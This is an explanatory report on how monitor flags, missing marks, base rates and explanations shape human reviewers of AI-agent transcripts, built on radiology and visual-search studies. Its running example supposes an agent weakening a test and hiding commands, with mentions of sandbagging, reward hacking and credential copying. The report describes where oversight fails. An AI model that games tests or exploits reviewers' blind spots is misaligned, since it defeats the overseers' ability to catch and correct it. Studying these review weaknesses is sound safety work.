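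Attitudes to AI, by contrast, did predict performance. About half of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes a week earlier. Among them, those who were more sceptical of AI caught more of the wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more of the right ones. Participants who had skipped the survey performed much like those who were enthusiastic about AI. Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers probably think well of AI and may therefore overlook its errors when they evaluate it. People who review transcripts at an AI company are presumably not especially sceptical of AI either.

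A company may not be able to fix the problem by making its reviewers more sceptical. The researchers did not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have done better because they differ from enthusiasts in other ways. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tried to change attitudes. Before the task, they showed some of their radiologists a video about the pitfalls of medical AI, others a video about its promise, and others one that covered both. The videos had little effect, and the radiologists still followed the wrong suggestions.

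## Why findings the AI leaves unmarked are missed

A reviewer who sees a mark on step 140 may also infer that the monitor read the other 211 steps and raised no objection. In the running example this is misleading, because the agent weakened a test at step 61. The reviewer can miss that in three ways. They may go straight to the mark and never see step 61. They may start on the rest of the run but stop once they have worked out what the encoded command was for. Or they may read step 61, notice the edited test, and let it pass because the monitor didn't mark it.

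All three produce the same omission error, so you can't tell from a count of misses which one happened. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes radiologists' perceptual errors, where they don't notice an abnormality, from cognitive errors, where they notice it but misinterpret it. One kind can cause the other. In one example from the paper, a radiologist in a busy session sees that the AI has marked nothing, signs the report without a close look and overlooks a small mass. The radiologist didn't see the mass because they had already decided that the missing marks were reassurance enough.

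### Fourteen cancers that the AI missed

The most direct evidence comes from Yan Chen's group at the University of Nottingham. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 10 readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms unaided, then judged the same 60 six weeks later with marks from Lunit, a commercial AI system, on every region it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers deliberately included many of the AI's mistakes in the set, which contained 14 cancers the AI had missed and 14 harmless cases it had marked, along with 26 cancers it had found and 6 harmless cases it had left unmarked.

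On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when they used it. A typical reader caught 10 of these cancers unaided and 5 or 6 with the AI.

The false marks did no such damage, and median specificity on the 14 harmless cases rose from 21% to 39%. One of these cases, pictured in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, was a normal mammogram with three false marks. Six of the ten readers reported something suspicious on it unaided, but only two did with the marks. These experienced readers could evidently disregard a wrong mark, as the specialists did in the aneurysm experiment, but they did much worse when a mark was missing.

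The eye tracker recorded small changes. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with the AI, against 0.47 without it. On the harmless cases with false marks, the average pause shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, the journalist Jeff Hall (2026) quotes the researchers, who attribute the missed cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, makes the stronger claim that the eye-tracking data "explained the mechanism".

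### Whether the gaze data explain the drop

Pesapane and AuntMinnie both report that readers looked less often and for less time at the cases that contained cancer. But Taib and colleagues, both in their abstract and in the passage Hall quotes from the full article, link the shorter fixations to the harmless cases with false marks, where readers' verdicts improved. So only one gaze measure is left to explain the missed cancers, the number of fixations per second, which fell by about 6%.

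AuntMinnie reports a median reading time of 25 seconds for cases without visible marks. Over that time, the two rates come to 11.8 and 11.0 fixations, a difference of less than one per case. Yet the typical reader missed nearly half of the cancers they had previously found. The one look a reader left out could have been the look at the cancer, but a rate for the whole case can't show where that look would have landed. That would require knowing whether the reader's eyes rested on each missed cancer, and for how long. If their eyes never reached it, the search failed, but if they looked at it for a second or two and still reported nothing, they probably saw something and dismissed it.

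Radiologists can search less of an image and still read it more accurately. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the gaze of 12 radiologists over 150 examinations, half of them with cancer. With AI support, the share of the breast that their gaze covered fell from 11.1% to 9.5%, a proportionally larger change than the one in Nottingham. They spent longer on the lesions (5.4 seconds, up from 4.4), and their AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Their attention moved from the rest of the breast to the lesions, which is the purpose of the aid. On chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* describes the opposite change. Radiologists took longer and their gaze covered more of the lungs when the marks were visible from the start. This was a small pilot, but it suggests that marks do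 not always narrow the search.

A change in readers' cut-off could produce the Nottingham result without any change in where they looked. In the bell-curve model, the fall in sensitivity on the missed cancers from 71% to 39% corresponds to a rise in the cut-off of about 0.8 standard deviations. Some of that rise may have nothing to do with missing marks. On the harmless cases with false marks, the share that readers wrongly called suspicious fell from 79% to 61%, which corresponds to a rise of about 0.5. If readers had simply become that much more reluctant to report anything in the second round, their sensitivity on the missed cancers would have dropped to about 51% anyway, and only the remaining 12 points would be due to the missing marks. This estimate is rough because it treats medians across ten people as if they described one person.

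The experiment can't rule this possibility out, because every reader did the unaided round first. The effect of the AI can't be separated from anything else that changed over the six weeks, such as the readers' mood or their idea of what the researchers wanted. Remembering the cases would more likely have helped readers in the second round than hurt them. If half of the readers had started with the AI, comparing the two halves would have shown how much the order mattered.

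The choice of cases also made missing marks unusually misleading. The AI had marked 65% of the cancers in the set and 70% of the harmless cases, so the absence of a mark was no evidence of health. A reader who took it as mild reassurance, which is sensible with a good system, was misled here. The 32-point drop therefore measures how badly readers can do when the AI fails, which happens less often in ordinary screening. Hall lists other limits that the researchers acknowledged: one vendor's software, few clean harmless cases, and readers with little experience of AI.

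### Seeing a lesion and letting it go

Alberdi's group at City University in London had found much the same pattern 22 years earlier, with older software. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, asked 20 readers to judge 60 cases with CAD. Half of the cases were cancers, and the software had failed on 20 of those 30. On nine it had placed no marks at all, and on eleven it had marked only the wrong places. The readers' sensitivity was so low, at 52%, that the researchers ran a second experiment to find out whether the cases were just very hard. In this one, 19 other readers saw the same films without CAD:

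| Type of case | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers with a correct mark | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers with marks only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Harmless cases with no marks | 94% | 88% |

People and the software tended to struggle with the same films. Unaided readers caught 90% of the cancers that the software had marked correctly but only 46% of those it had left unmarked. Readers with CAD caught even fewer of the unmarked cancers, less than half as many as readers without it.

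The bottom two rows suggest that a raised cut-off would explain a little over half of that gap, and that some loss of ability to tell cancers from harmless cases would explain the rest. With CAD, readers wrongly recalled 6% of the unmarked harmless cases for further tests, half the unaided rate. If the unaided readers had only raised their cut-off until they too recalled 6%, they would still have caught about 32% of the unmarked cancers, compared with the CAD group's 21%.

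Results for cancers that were probably invisible on the films support the cut-off account. Six senior readers re-examined all 30 cancers knowing the answers, and the researchers used their judgements to class six as probably invisible. Four of those six were among the nine unmarked cancers. The published percentages imply that unaided readers recalled these four in roughly a third of readings, and readers with CAD in about 6%. If the cancers really were invisible, the unaided readers were reacting to something else on the film, and the lower recall rate with CAD can't be a failure to find the cancer. It looks more like reassurance from the absence of marks, or a general difference in how readily the two groups recalled patients. A general difference is a real worry because the researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random, and the CAD group also did somewhat worse on correctly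 marked cancers, where the software should have helped. Without the six doubtful cancers, the gap on unmarked cancers is smaller, but readers with CAD still recalled 33% against 54% for unaided readers.

Alberdi and colleagues thought both explanations probably played a part, with some readers not finishing their search and others noticing an ambiguous sign but deciding it was not cancer because the software had not marked it. The manufacturer had designed the software to help people notice things, not to classify what they had already noticed. Some readers seem not to have realised how often it was failing. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four believed the software had not missed a larger share of cancers than in earlier sessions, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer of them were distracting.

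Patient Care Online reports a similar finding from an American experiment with 341 mammograms, led by Dr Taplin. When the software did not mark a visible lesion, doctors were less likely to recommend further tests than when they worked without the software. Taplin suggested that they might be trusting the software's interpretation over their own. The result is consistent with doctors seeing a lesion and dismissing it, but doesn't prove that they did, because a doctor can overlook a lesion that someone else can see.

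### A contrary report from 2008

In one contrary account, a June 2008 report on a talk Alberdi gave in Barcelona, AuntMinnieEurope wrote that readers were more likely to mark an area if CAD had placed no prompt there. If that were right, readers would be making up for the software's gaps by searching harder where it had marked nothing, and there would be little reason to worry about omission errors.

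The paper behind the talk contains the opposite result. In *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) reanalysed a large trial in which 50 readers had judged the same cases with and without CAD, in random order, which removes the main weakness of the 2004 comparison. They used the readers' paper forms to work out which features each reader had marked. In the 45 cancer cases that at least one reader had missed, CAD had correctly marked 48 of the 82 features that an expert had identified as showing cancer. With CAD, readers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to mark those 48 features and 4.7 points less likely to mark the other 34. The news article also says, a few paragraphs earlier, that missing prompts made readers less likely to recall a case. "More likely" was almost certainly a slip for "less likely".

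These effects are much smaller than the drops in the two experiments above, presumably because the trial did not concentrate on the software's failures. They are also easy to overlook because, averaged over all 82 features, the gain and the loss nearly cancel, leaving a fall of one point that could be chance. A false mark made readers 12 points more likely to mark a harmless feature, so they were not ignoring the marks. But the trial's original analysis had found no significant effect of CAD on sensitivity, which could have been taken to mean that they were.

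The forms also provide some evidence that readers did not notice the missed lesions, rather than noticing and dismissing them. Readers could mark a feature and still rate it as insignificant. If they had usually noticed the lesions and dismissed them, the number of marked lesions would have held steady while the suspicion ratings fell. Instead, readers left the lesions off the forms altogether. However, a busy reader may not record something they have already dismissed.

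### Stopping once the marks are dealt with

In 2012, Trafton Drew and colleagues tested how marks affect search, using an artificial CAD system they had designed to perform about as well as a good commercial one. According to AuntMinnie's *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, people spent much more time on the marked areas and searched the rest of the image less completely than they did without marks. They found more of the marked targets but fewer of the unmarked ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. *The message matters* calls this pattern the over-reliance effect and cites several experiments in which people missed more cancers outside the marks than they did without CAD.

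*Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites earlier work suggesting that the effects are strongest when the marks are on the screen from the start, and weaker when they appear after a first decision. A person who has already searched the whole image can't stop early because of a mark. This is one argument for showing marks only on request.

### What an unmarked passage tells the reviewer

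Paying less attention to unmarked material is not foolish in itself. Imagine 1,000 passages from agent transcripts, 100 of which contain a problem. The monitor marks 80 of the 100 problems and 90 of the 900 harmless passages. That leaves 830 passages without a mark, and 20 of them are problems. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an unmarked passage is a problem is therefore

(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.02 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 2.4%

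Before the monitor ran, every passage had a 10% chance of containing a problem. For a marked passage, the chance is now 80 ÷ 170, or 47%. A reviewer with an hour will find about twenty times as many problems per passage by reading marked passages as by reading unmarked ones. Alberdi and colleagues made the same point about mammograms. They observed that it can be rational to rely on missing marks when the software places so many that a missing mark is more informative than a mark.

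The same logic applies to the reviewer's cut-off. The formula from the previous section, ln(r) ÷ d′, gives the ideal shift. A missing mark is less common among problems (20%) than among harmless passages (90%), so r is 0.22, and a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 should raise the cut-off by about 1.0 for unmarked passages. For marked ones, r is 8 and the cut-off should fall by about 1.4. If the reviewer has time for all 1,000 passages, starts from a neutral cut-off and makes exactly these adjustments, the results are:

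| Outcome | Without marks | With marks and ideal adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Problems found among the 80 that the monitor marked | 62 | 79 |
| Problems found among the 20 that the monitor missed | 15 | 8 |
| Harmless passages wrongly confirmed, out of 900 | 204 | 99 |

This reviewer does better overall with the marks, finding 87 problems instead of 77 and raising half as many false alarms. But they catch only 8 of the 20 problems the monitor missed, about half as many as without the marks. Their sensitivity on those problems falls from 77% to 40%, close to the drop that Taib and colleagues measured. The fall comes entirely from using the evidence correctly. The reviewer read every passage and was neither lazy nor gullible.

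This is a good trade if the company wants as many correct verdicts as possible, but a bad one if it employs the reviewer to find the monitor's mistakes, because the monitor has already marked 80 of the problems and only the other 20 depend on a human. Sensible use of a missing mark makes the reviewer's verdicts more like the monitor's, and a check is useful only to the extent that its result can differ. A reviewer who reads only the marked passages can never bring the total found above 80, however skilled. The table also overstates how much the reviewer would add, since it assumes that the reviewer and the monitor find different passages difficult. The unmarked cancers in the 2004 experiment suggest otherwise, and people miss a larger share of anything as rare as one in forty.

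The 2.4% depends on the monitor marking 80% of problems, which is an average over different kinds of problem. Suppose the monitor marks only 20% of a particular kind, such as weakened tests. If such problems also occurred in 10% of passages, an unmarked passage would still have a 9% chance of containing one, and the reviewer would have hardly any reason to relax. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser raises the related concern that readers who are used to an AI system that performs well may not notice when a software update makes it worse.

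Human readers also depart from this ideal in a way that Bayes' rule would not predict. Zheng et al. (2001), in *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments*, had seven radiologists read 120 cases without marks and with marks at four levels of accuracy. The software marked either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities and placed either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image. The most accurate marks improved the radiologists' performance. As the marks got worse, the radiologists missed more abnormalities in the unmarked areas. When the software marked only half of the abnormalities, the absence of a mark was weak evidence that an area was normal, so the radiologists should have searched unmarked areas harder.

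*Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms* (Poller, Zheng and colleagues, 2002), a companion experiment, found that increasing false marks from 0.5 to 2 per image made a radiologist worse at finding abnormalities elsewhere. More false marks are not a reason to search unmarked areas less carefully. If the monitor in the example marked 40% of harmless passages instead of 10%, an unmarked passage would have a 3.6% chance of being a problem, slightly more than before. A more plausible explanation than trust in the software is that each false mark uses up time and attention, since false marks ought to reduce trust.

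The radiologist in that companion experiment did nearly the same job as a reviewer who checks a monitor for misses, ignoring every marked region and looking for abnormalities only in the unmarked areas. Under the four kinds of marking, this reader found between 43% and 60% of the abnormalities there, compared with 76% when there were no marks. This was only one reader, and the comparison is fair only if the unmarked abnormalities were no harder to find than the others. Still, it suggests that deciding to disregard the marks is not enough to remove their effect. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* found something similar with warnings. A mild warning had little effect. Telling people outright not to use the CAD reduced their misses in one experiment, but not in another where cancers were rarer, and in every experiment people did worse when the marks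 were wrong.

These results complicate the Nottingham group's advice to vendors, which is to minimise missed cancers without increasing the number of marks, even if that means more false marks, which readers seem able to dismiss. A lower threshold normally produces more marks. AuntMinnie reports that median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more, and Zheng's and Poller's radiologists missed more elsewhere when there were extra false marks.

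### The same misses in a long transcript

All of these experiments used images, so applying their findings to transcripts requires inference. Missing a problem because the reviewer never saw it is probably more common with transcripts. Four mammogram images fit on a display, and even a hurried reader sees most of them, if only in peripheral vision. Clickable citations make a monitor's claims easy to check, but they also make it easy to skip the rest of the transcript. A reviewer who clicks from the monitor's explanation to step 140 has not even glimpsed step 61.

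Even a careful reviewer can stop early. The flag on the payment software raises a specific question about whether the agent encoded a command to hide it. A good reviewer reads the steps just before the command and correctly concludes that the encoding was innocent. That answers the question, so they dismiss the flag and close the transcript. This avoids the commission error but makes the omission error harder to repair. If they had wrongly confirmed the concealment, somebody investigating it might have read the whole run and found the weakened test.

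Reviewers are most likely to dismiss an unmarked finding when the evidence is ambiguous. Programmers often have good reasons to change a test when they change the code, so the edit at step 61 could be legitimate. An unsure reviewer may reason that the monitor read all 212 steps, marked one, and would have marked step 61 too if it mattered. This inference is weaker than it looks because a monitor marks only what its developers set it to detect. For example, a scanner for sandbagging may mark a weakened test no more often than any harmless step. In that case r is 1, the ideal shift is zero, and the missing mark is no evidence either way about step 61. The reviewer can know this only if the screen shows what the monitor was set to detect as well as what it found.

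A review tool can tell these kinds of misses apart more cheaply than an eye tracker by recording which steps appeared on the screen, in what order and for how long. If step 61 never appeared, the reviewer did not see it, and the order of the other steps shows whether they went straight to the marked step or were searching more widely and stopped after judging it. If step 61 stayed on the screen long enough to read and the reviewer reported nothing, they may have dismissed it, misunderstood it or stopped paying attention. The log doesn't show which of these happened, and asking the reviewer what they made of step 61 reveals that there was something to find.

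## What reading only flagged transcripts does to judgement

Before a reviewer sees a label or a mark, they know that the monitor flagged the transcript. How strongly they should suspect a problem depends on the prevalence of real problems in the queue. In the earlier sandbagging example, flagging raised the prevalence from 0.2% to 3%. A more precise monitor might raise it to 80%. As reviewers work, they learn roughly how common real problems are, and this expectation affects their verdicts. People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare and raise more false alarms when it is common, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

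### How strict a reviewer should be

Some of this is rational. Suppose that missing a problem and confirming a harmless case are equally bad, so that the reviewer should confirm whenever a real problem is more likely than not. In the bell-curve model, an impression x standard deviations above the neutral point is e^(d′x) times as common among real problems as among harmless cases. Multiplying this by the odds before reading, p ÷ (1 − p), gives the odds after reading. They reach even at

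ideal cut-off = ln((1 − p) ÷ p) ÷ d′

where p is the prevalence. At 50% the logarithm is zero, so the ideal cut-off is neutral. At 1% it is ln(99), or 4.6, and a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 should put the cut-off 3.1 standard deviations above neutral. This reviewer would confirm about 1% of the real problems and almost none of the harmless cases.

No safety team would want a cut-off that treats both errors as equally bad, because missing a problem is usually worse than investigating a harmless run. If a miss is k times as bad, the ideal cut-off becomes (ln((1 − p) ÷ p) − ln(k)) ÷ d′, where p is the prevalence of problems and d′ measures how well the reviewer can tell them from harmless runs. At a prevalence of 1%, this cut-off is zero, favouring neither answer, if one miss is as bad as 99 false confirmations.

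### What people do when targets are rare

In the founding experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent objects. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports that they missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Wolfe and Van Wert later ran a simulated baggage search in which 98% of the bags contained a target, and false alarms rose, according to the abstract quoted in *The Limits of Visual Inspection* on Schneier on Security.

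*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's cut-offs were stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, while d′ hardly changed. The 1.8 is measured against the spread between participants, so it is not a value of c. Professionals and novices did not reliably differ. The true effect may be smaller, since the less precise studies reported larger shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

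Radiologists miss more cancers when few of the mammograms they read show cancer. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of a screening service over nine months. The radiologists there missed about 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists who later read all 100 cases in one session missed far fewer.

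A stricter cut-off only partly explains why people miss rare targets. Eye-tracking work that Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) cite in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* found that most of these misses occurred because people stopped searching before they had looked at the target. Stopping early reduces both correct reports and false alarms, so it can look like a stricter cut-off in the statistics even though the person never weighed the evidence. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) argue in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* that inattention causes most misses, based on 60 people who searched for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence. Asking transcript reviewers to confirm flags on weaker evidence would help if they had read the relevant step and let it pass, but not if they were skimming.

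Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, found no rise in misses when lesions were rare, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people did miss targets more often when they were rare, but they didn't raise fewer false alarms. Reviewers of a queue with few real problems may therefore miss more of them without the drop in false alarms that the formula predicts.

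### A set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, compared three readings of the same 758 mammograms, half of them from women who received a cancer diagnosis within two years. The first reading took place in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. Years later, three other radiologists read the set without AI and then, after six weeks, with a commercial AI system. Nobody told them how common cancer was. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates:

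| Reading | Cancers recalled | Healthy women cleared | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Later reading without AI | 81% | 67% | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Later reading with AI | 75% | 86% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% | 2.2 | 0.6 |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the later readers gradually realised that the set contained many cancers and subconsciously became more willing to recall women. The fall in c fits this explanation, but the fall in d′ doesn't. If nothing but their cut-off had changed, readers who recalled 81% of the cancers should still have cleared about 94% of the healthy women, but they cleared 67%. The later readers had no earlier images, biopsy histories or reported symptoms, which probably accounts for much of the difference. They were also different people from the original readers, and their decisions didn't affect any patient's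 care.

Seeing the AI's output then led the radiologists to recall fewer cases. The AI's threshold for a positive result was strict for this set, because an earlier study had chosen it to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening. In the individual readings, radiologists changed 168 verdicts from suspicious to clear after seeing the AI's output, and only 6 from clear to suspicious. About a third of the 168 were cancers. After the radiologists had discussed the cases, the AI's net effect was 23 fewer cancers recalled and 71 fewer false recalls. The AI did provide some real help, because a stricter cut-off alone would have cut the share of cancers recalled to about 60%.

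A monitor's threshold could also affect how much evidence its reviewers require before they call something a problem. Developers normally set the threshold to limit the number of flags across all traffic, where problems are very rare. If the screen shows the score or the threshold as well as the flag, reviewers may require equally strong evidence in the flagged queue, where problems are much more common.

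### Marks on rare cancers

Kunar and colleagues tested the effects of cancer rarity and software marks together. They pasted cancers into healthy mammograms and trained non-radiologists to find them. In the main experiment, 24 people searched 200 images, half of which contained a cancer, and 5,000 images, 2% of which did. A red box represented the software's mark. It surrounded 60% of the cancers, appeared elsewhere on the image for 20% and was absent for the other 20%. It also appeared on 24% of the healthy images.

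| Position of the box | Cancers missed at 50% prevalence | Cancers missed at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| On the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Elsewhere on the image | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| No box | 1.7% | 25.8% |

A separate group that searched without boxes missed 0.7% of the cancers at the higher prevalence and 10.2% at the lower. A missing box therefore raised the miss rate by about one percentage point when cancers were common and about 16 points when they were rare. This makes sense as a response to the odds, because an image without a box in the 2% condition had only a 0.5% chance of containing a cancer. People dismissed such images in about two-thirds of a second.

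A later experiment that was closer to real screening found no clear effect of rarity. People looked for several kinds of cancerous and benign masses, again with boxes. They missed 16.3% of the cancers that had no box when masses were rare and 13.5% when masses were common, a difference that could be chance. Transcript reviewers also look for many kinds of problem, so the effect on them could be smaller than the first experiment suggests.

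Kunar (2022) tested whether the timing of the boxes matters when cancers are rare, using 1,000 images, 10% of which showed cancer. People missed 29% of the cancers when the boxes were there from the start, and 21% when they had to give a verdict without the boxes and then look again with them. False alarm rates were about the same. In another experiment, people could choose whether to see the boxes after their first verdict. They chose to see them for only 34% of the images and missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared automatically. However, their false alarm rate was lower, at 17% compared with 30%.

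### Two queues

Imagine two queues of 500 flagged transcripts. In the first, 80% of the flags are real, and in the second 3% are. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 who treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, and adjusts perfectly, gets these results:

| | Mostly real flags | Mostly false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal cut-off | −0.9 | +2.3 |
| Real problems confirmed | 381 of 400 | 1 of 15 |
| Harmless cases wrongly confirmed | 57 of 100 | about 1 of 485 |

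In the first queue, the reviewer confirms more than half of the false alarms and adds little to the monitor's verdict. In the second, they miss 14 of the 15 real problems and do barely better than someone who dismisses everything unread. Real reviewers' errors would probably be much less extreme, but the experiments suggest they would lean in the same directions.

A reviewer whose queue is full of real reward hacking may also be poor at noticing the one agent that is copying credentials. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes players of a baggage-screening game who spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players seemed to respond to each item's frequency separately, although unfamiliar items may also be harder to recognise.

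In Caruso and colleagues' meta-analysis, people shifted their cut-off more when they learned after every case whether they had been right. Without feedback, the shift can reverse, so that people sorting items one at a time may apply a category more loosely as it becomes rare. Transcript review involves both searching, such as finding step 61, and sorting, such as deciding whether an edited test counts as circumvention. A reviewer who sees few real cases and gets no feedback might therefore start confirming milder ones.

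In practice, reviewers may hear about their false alarms but seldom about their misses, because someone investigates the flags they confirm but not the ones they dismiss. Over time, this should make them less willing to confirm flags. Caruso and colleagues describe the reverse effect in a mammogram experiment, where exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report a cancer, even though cancers were rare.

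### Do people stop listening to a monitor that is usually wrong?

The fear about the second queue is that reviewers who have dismissed forty innocent base64 commands will also dismiss a forty-first that hides something. Hospital staff call this alarm fatigue. Kunar's experiments are relevant because most of the boxes were false, but they offer surprisingly little support for this fear.

In the 2% condition described above, only 60 of the 1,250 boxes, or about 5%, surrounded a cancer. People still missed far fewer of the cancers with boxes than of those without, so they had not learned to ignore the boxes. In the experiment with several kinds of mass, boxes also influenced people even when most were wrong. A false box made people more likely to report a mass on an empty image, raising the rate from 27% to 46% when 57% of the boxes were right, and from 32% to 47% when only 9% were right.

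*The message matters* replaced the boxes with a text message beside the mammogram, which is closer to a flag on a transcript. Although 90 of the 110 messages suggesting a cancer were wrong, people raised more false alarms on images with these messages. They missed the fewest cancers when the message said "Cancer Present" and appeared only on suspect images. They missed more when all the remaining images had a message saying that cancer was absent or unlikely.

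These results are only mildly reassuring about transcript review. The participants got no feedback during the main task, so they could not easily tell how often the software was wrong. Kunar and colleagues had also told their participants that if there was a cancer, a box would most likely mark it. Checking a false box took about a second, whereas a transcript reviewer may spend twenty minutes confirming that an encoded command was harmless, which gives them a much stronger reason to skip the next one.

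### When a shift is justified

A reviewer's shift in cut-off is justified if it reflects how common problems are in the queue and how bad each kind of mistake is. In the second queue, a neutral cut-off is right if one missed problem is as bad as about 32 false confirmations. A reviewer who becomes stricter than that because false alarms are tedious is putting their own time ahead of the company's interests.

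Reviewers can also count the same evidence twice. The sandbagging queue's 3% prevalence already takes the flag into account; without the flag, it would be 0.2%. A reviewer who knows the 3% figure and then lowers the cut-off because "the monitor must have had a reason" is counting the flag again. A label or mark justifies moving the cut-off further only if it helps distinguish between flagged transcripts.

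Reading less closely is different, because it leaves the reviewer with less evidence. It may still be a sensible use of limited time if nearly every flag is false, but then the company has much less human review than a reader would infer from its figures.

A cut-off that suits one queue does harm when the reviewer applies it to another. Son, Park and Hyun (2016), in *Separating Decision Criteria Between Two Independent Visual Searches Is Difficult*, had people alternate between two searches, one with a target prevalence of 10%, 50% or 90% and the other always with 50%. Prevalence in the first search affected performance on the second only when the items in both looked the same. Transcripts from two queues usually look alike, since they come from similar agents and appear in the same tool.

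A reviewer who moved from the queue of mostly real flags to the other queue and kept the same cut-off would confirm 14 of its 15 real problems, but also 276 of its 485 harmless cases. A reviewer who moved in the opposite direction would confirm only 24 of 400 real problems. These are extreme cases, but researchers have deliberately used a milder version to help people find rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, and that only short bursts of common targets with feedback worked. These bursts also increased false alarms.

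Instructions can also affect reviewers' judgement. Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff (2021) found in *Great expectations* that small differences in the initial instructions changed how people searched when they got no feedback. The mix of flagged transcripts may also change without reviewers knowing. If developers lower the monitor's threshold overnight to catch more problems, a smaller share of the flags will normally be real problems, and reviewers will start the morning with a cut-off suited to the previous day's flags.

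## What explanations, summaries and confidence scores add

A monitor usually gives the reviewer more than a label. In the running example, it also explains that encoding can hide a command from security filters and that the agent gave no reason for using encoding. Both statements are true, but the monitor's conclusion is false. An explanation like this contains facts from the transcript, an argument about what they mean, and a verdict. A company could show its reviewers any of these without the others.

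### Evidence without a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested these elements separately in a series of fact-checking experiments, reported in *Human-AI Complementarity*. People recruited online judged whether single sentences from a chatbot's answers were accurate. A language model trained for the task judged the same sentences. It broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and took the most common verdict. The model's confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict.

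The model was correct on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. People did better than the model only where its confidence was low, so the main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or less. The model was correct on 60.5% of these. Reviewers would be in a similar position at a company that sent them only the cases its monitor could not classify confidently.

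Ten separate groups, with an average of 72 people each, rated the sentences. One group worked unaided, eight saw different parts of the model's output, and one saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. These are the results for three of the groups (the 45% is calculated from the other figures):

| What raters saw | Correct when the model was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
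|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The quotations helped raters when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Reasoning and verdicts helped more when the model was right, but when it was wrong they lowered raters' accuracy by about 16 points compared with no AI assistance. With the confidence score added, accuracy was 84% when the model was right, but again significantly lower than with no assistance when it was wrong.

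A signal detection analysis treats each rater as deciding whether the model's verdict is correct, and counts a rating that matches the verdict as acceptance. Unaided raters, who never saw the verdict, matched 71% of the correct verdicts and 38% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ (a measure of how well they told the two apart) of about 0.9. With quotations, d′ rose to about 1.2 and the cut-off for accepting a verdict hardly changed. With the reasoning and verdicts added, d′ was only about 1.0, but the cut-off fell by almost 0.5. So the quotations mainly helped raters tell correct verdicts from wrong ones, while the rest of the output mainly made them more willing to agree.

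It is less clear which part of the annotation made raters less accurate. A verdict with a confidence score, but no quotations or reasoning, also made them significantly less accurate where the model was wrong. Their accuracy there also fell with a verdict alone and with reasoning but no verdict, though these drops could be due to chance. At least one of the two narrowly missed significance, so the experiment doesn't show that a verdict alone is harmless, and the earlier experiments on labels without explanations suggest that it isn't.

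The advantage of quotations is also less certain than the table suggests. Jain and colleagues compared nine formats with the unaided group, and only quotations significantly raised overall accuracy, but one moderately significant result among nine is not strong evidence. When they compared the formats directly, quotations clearly beat only the verdict with a confidence score and the opposing arguments, and their lead over the full output could be due to chance.

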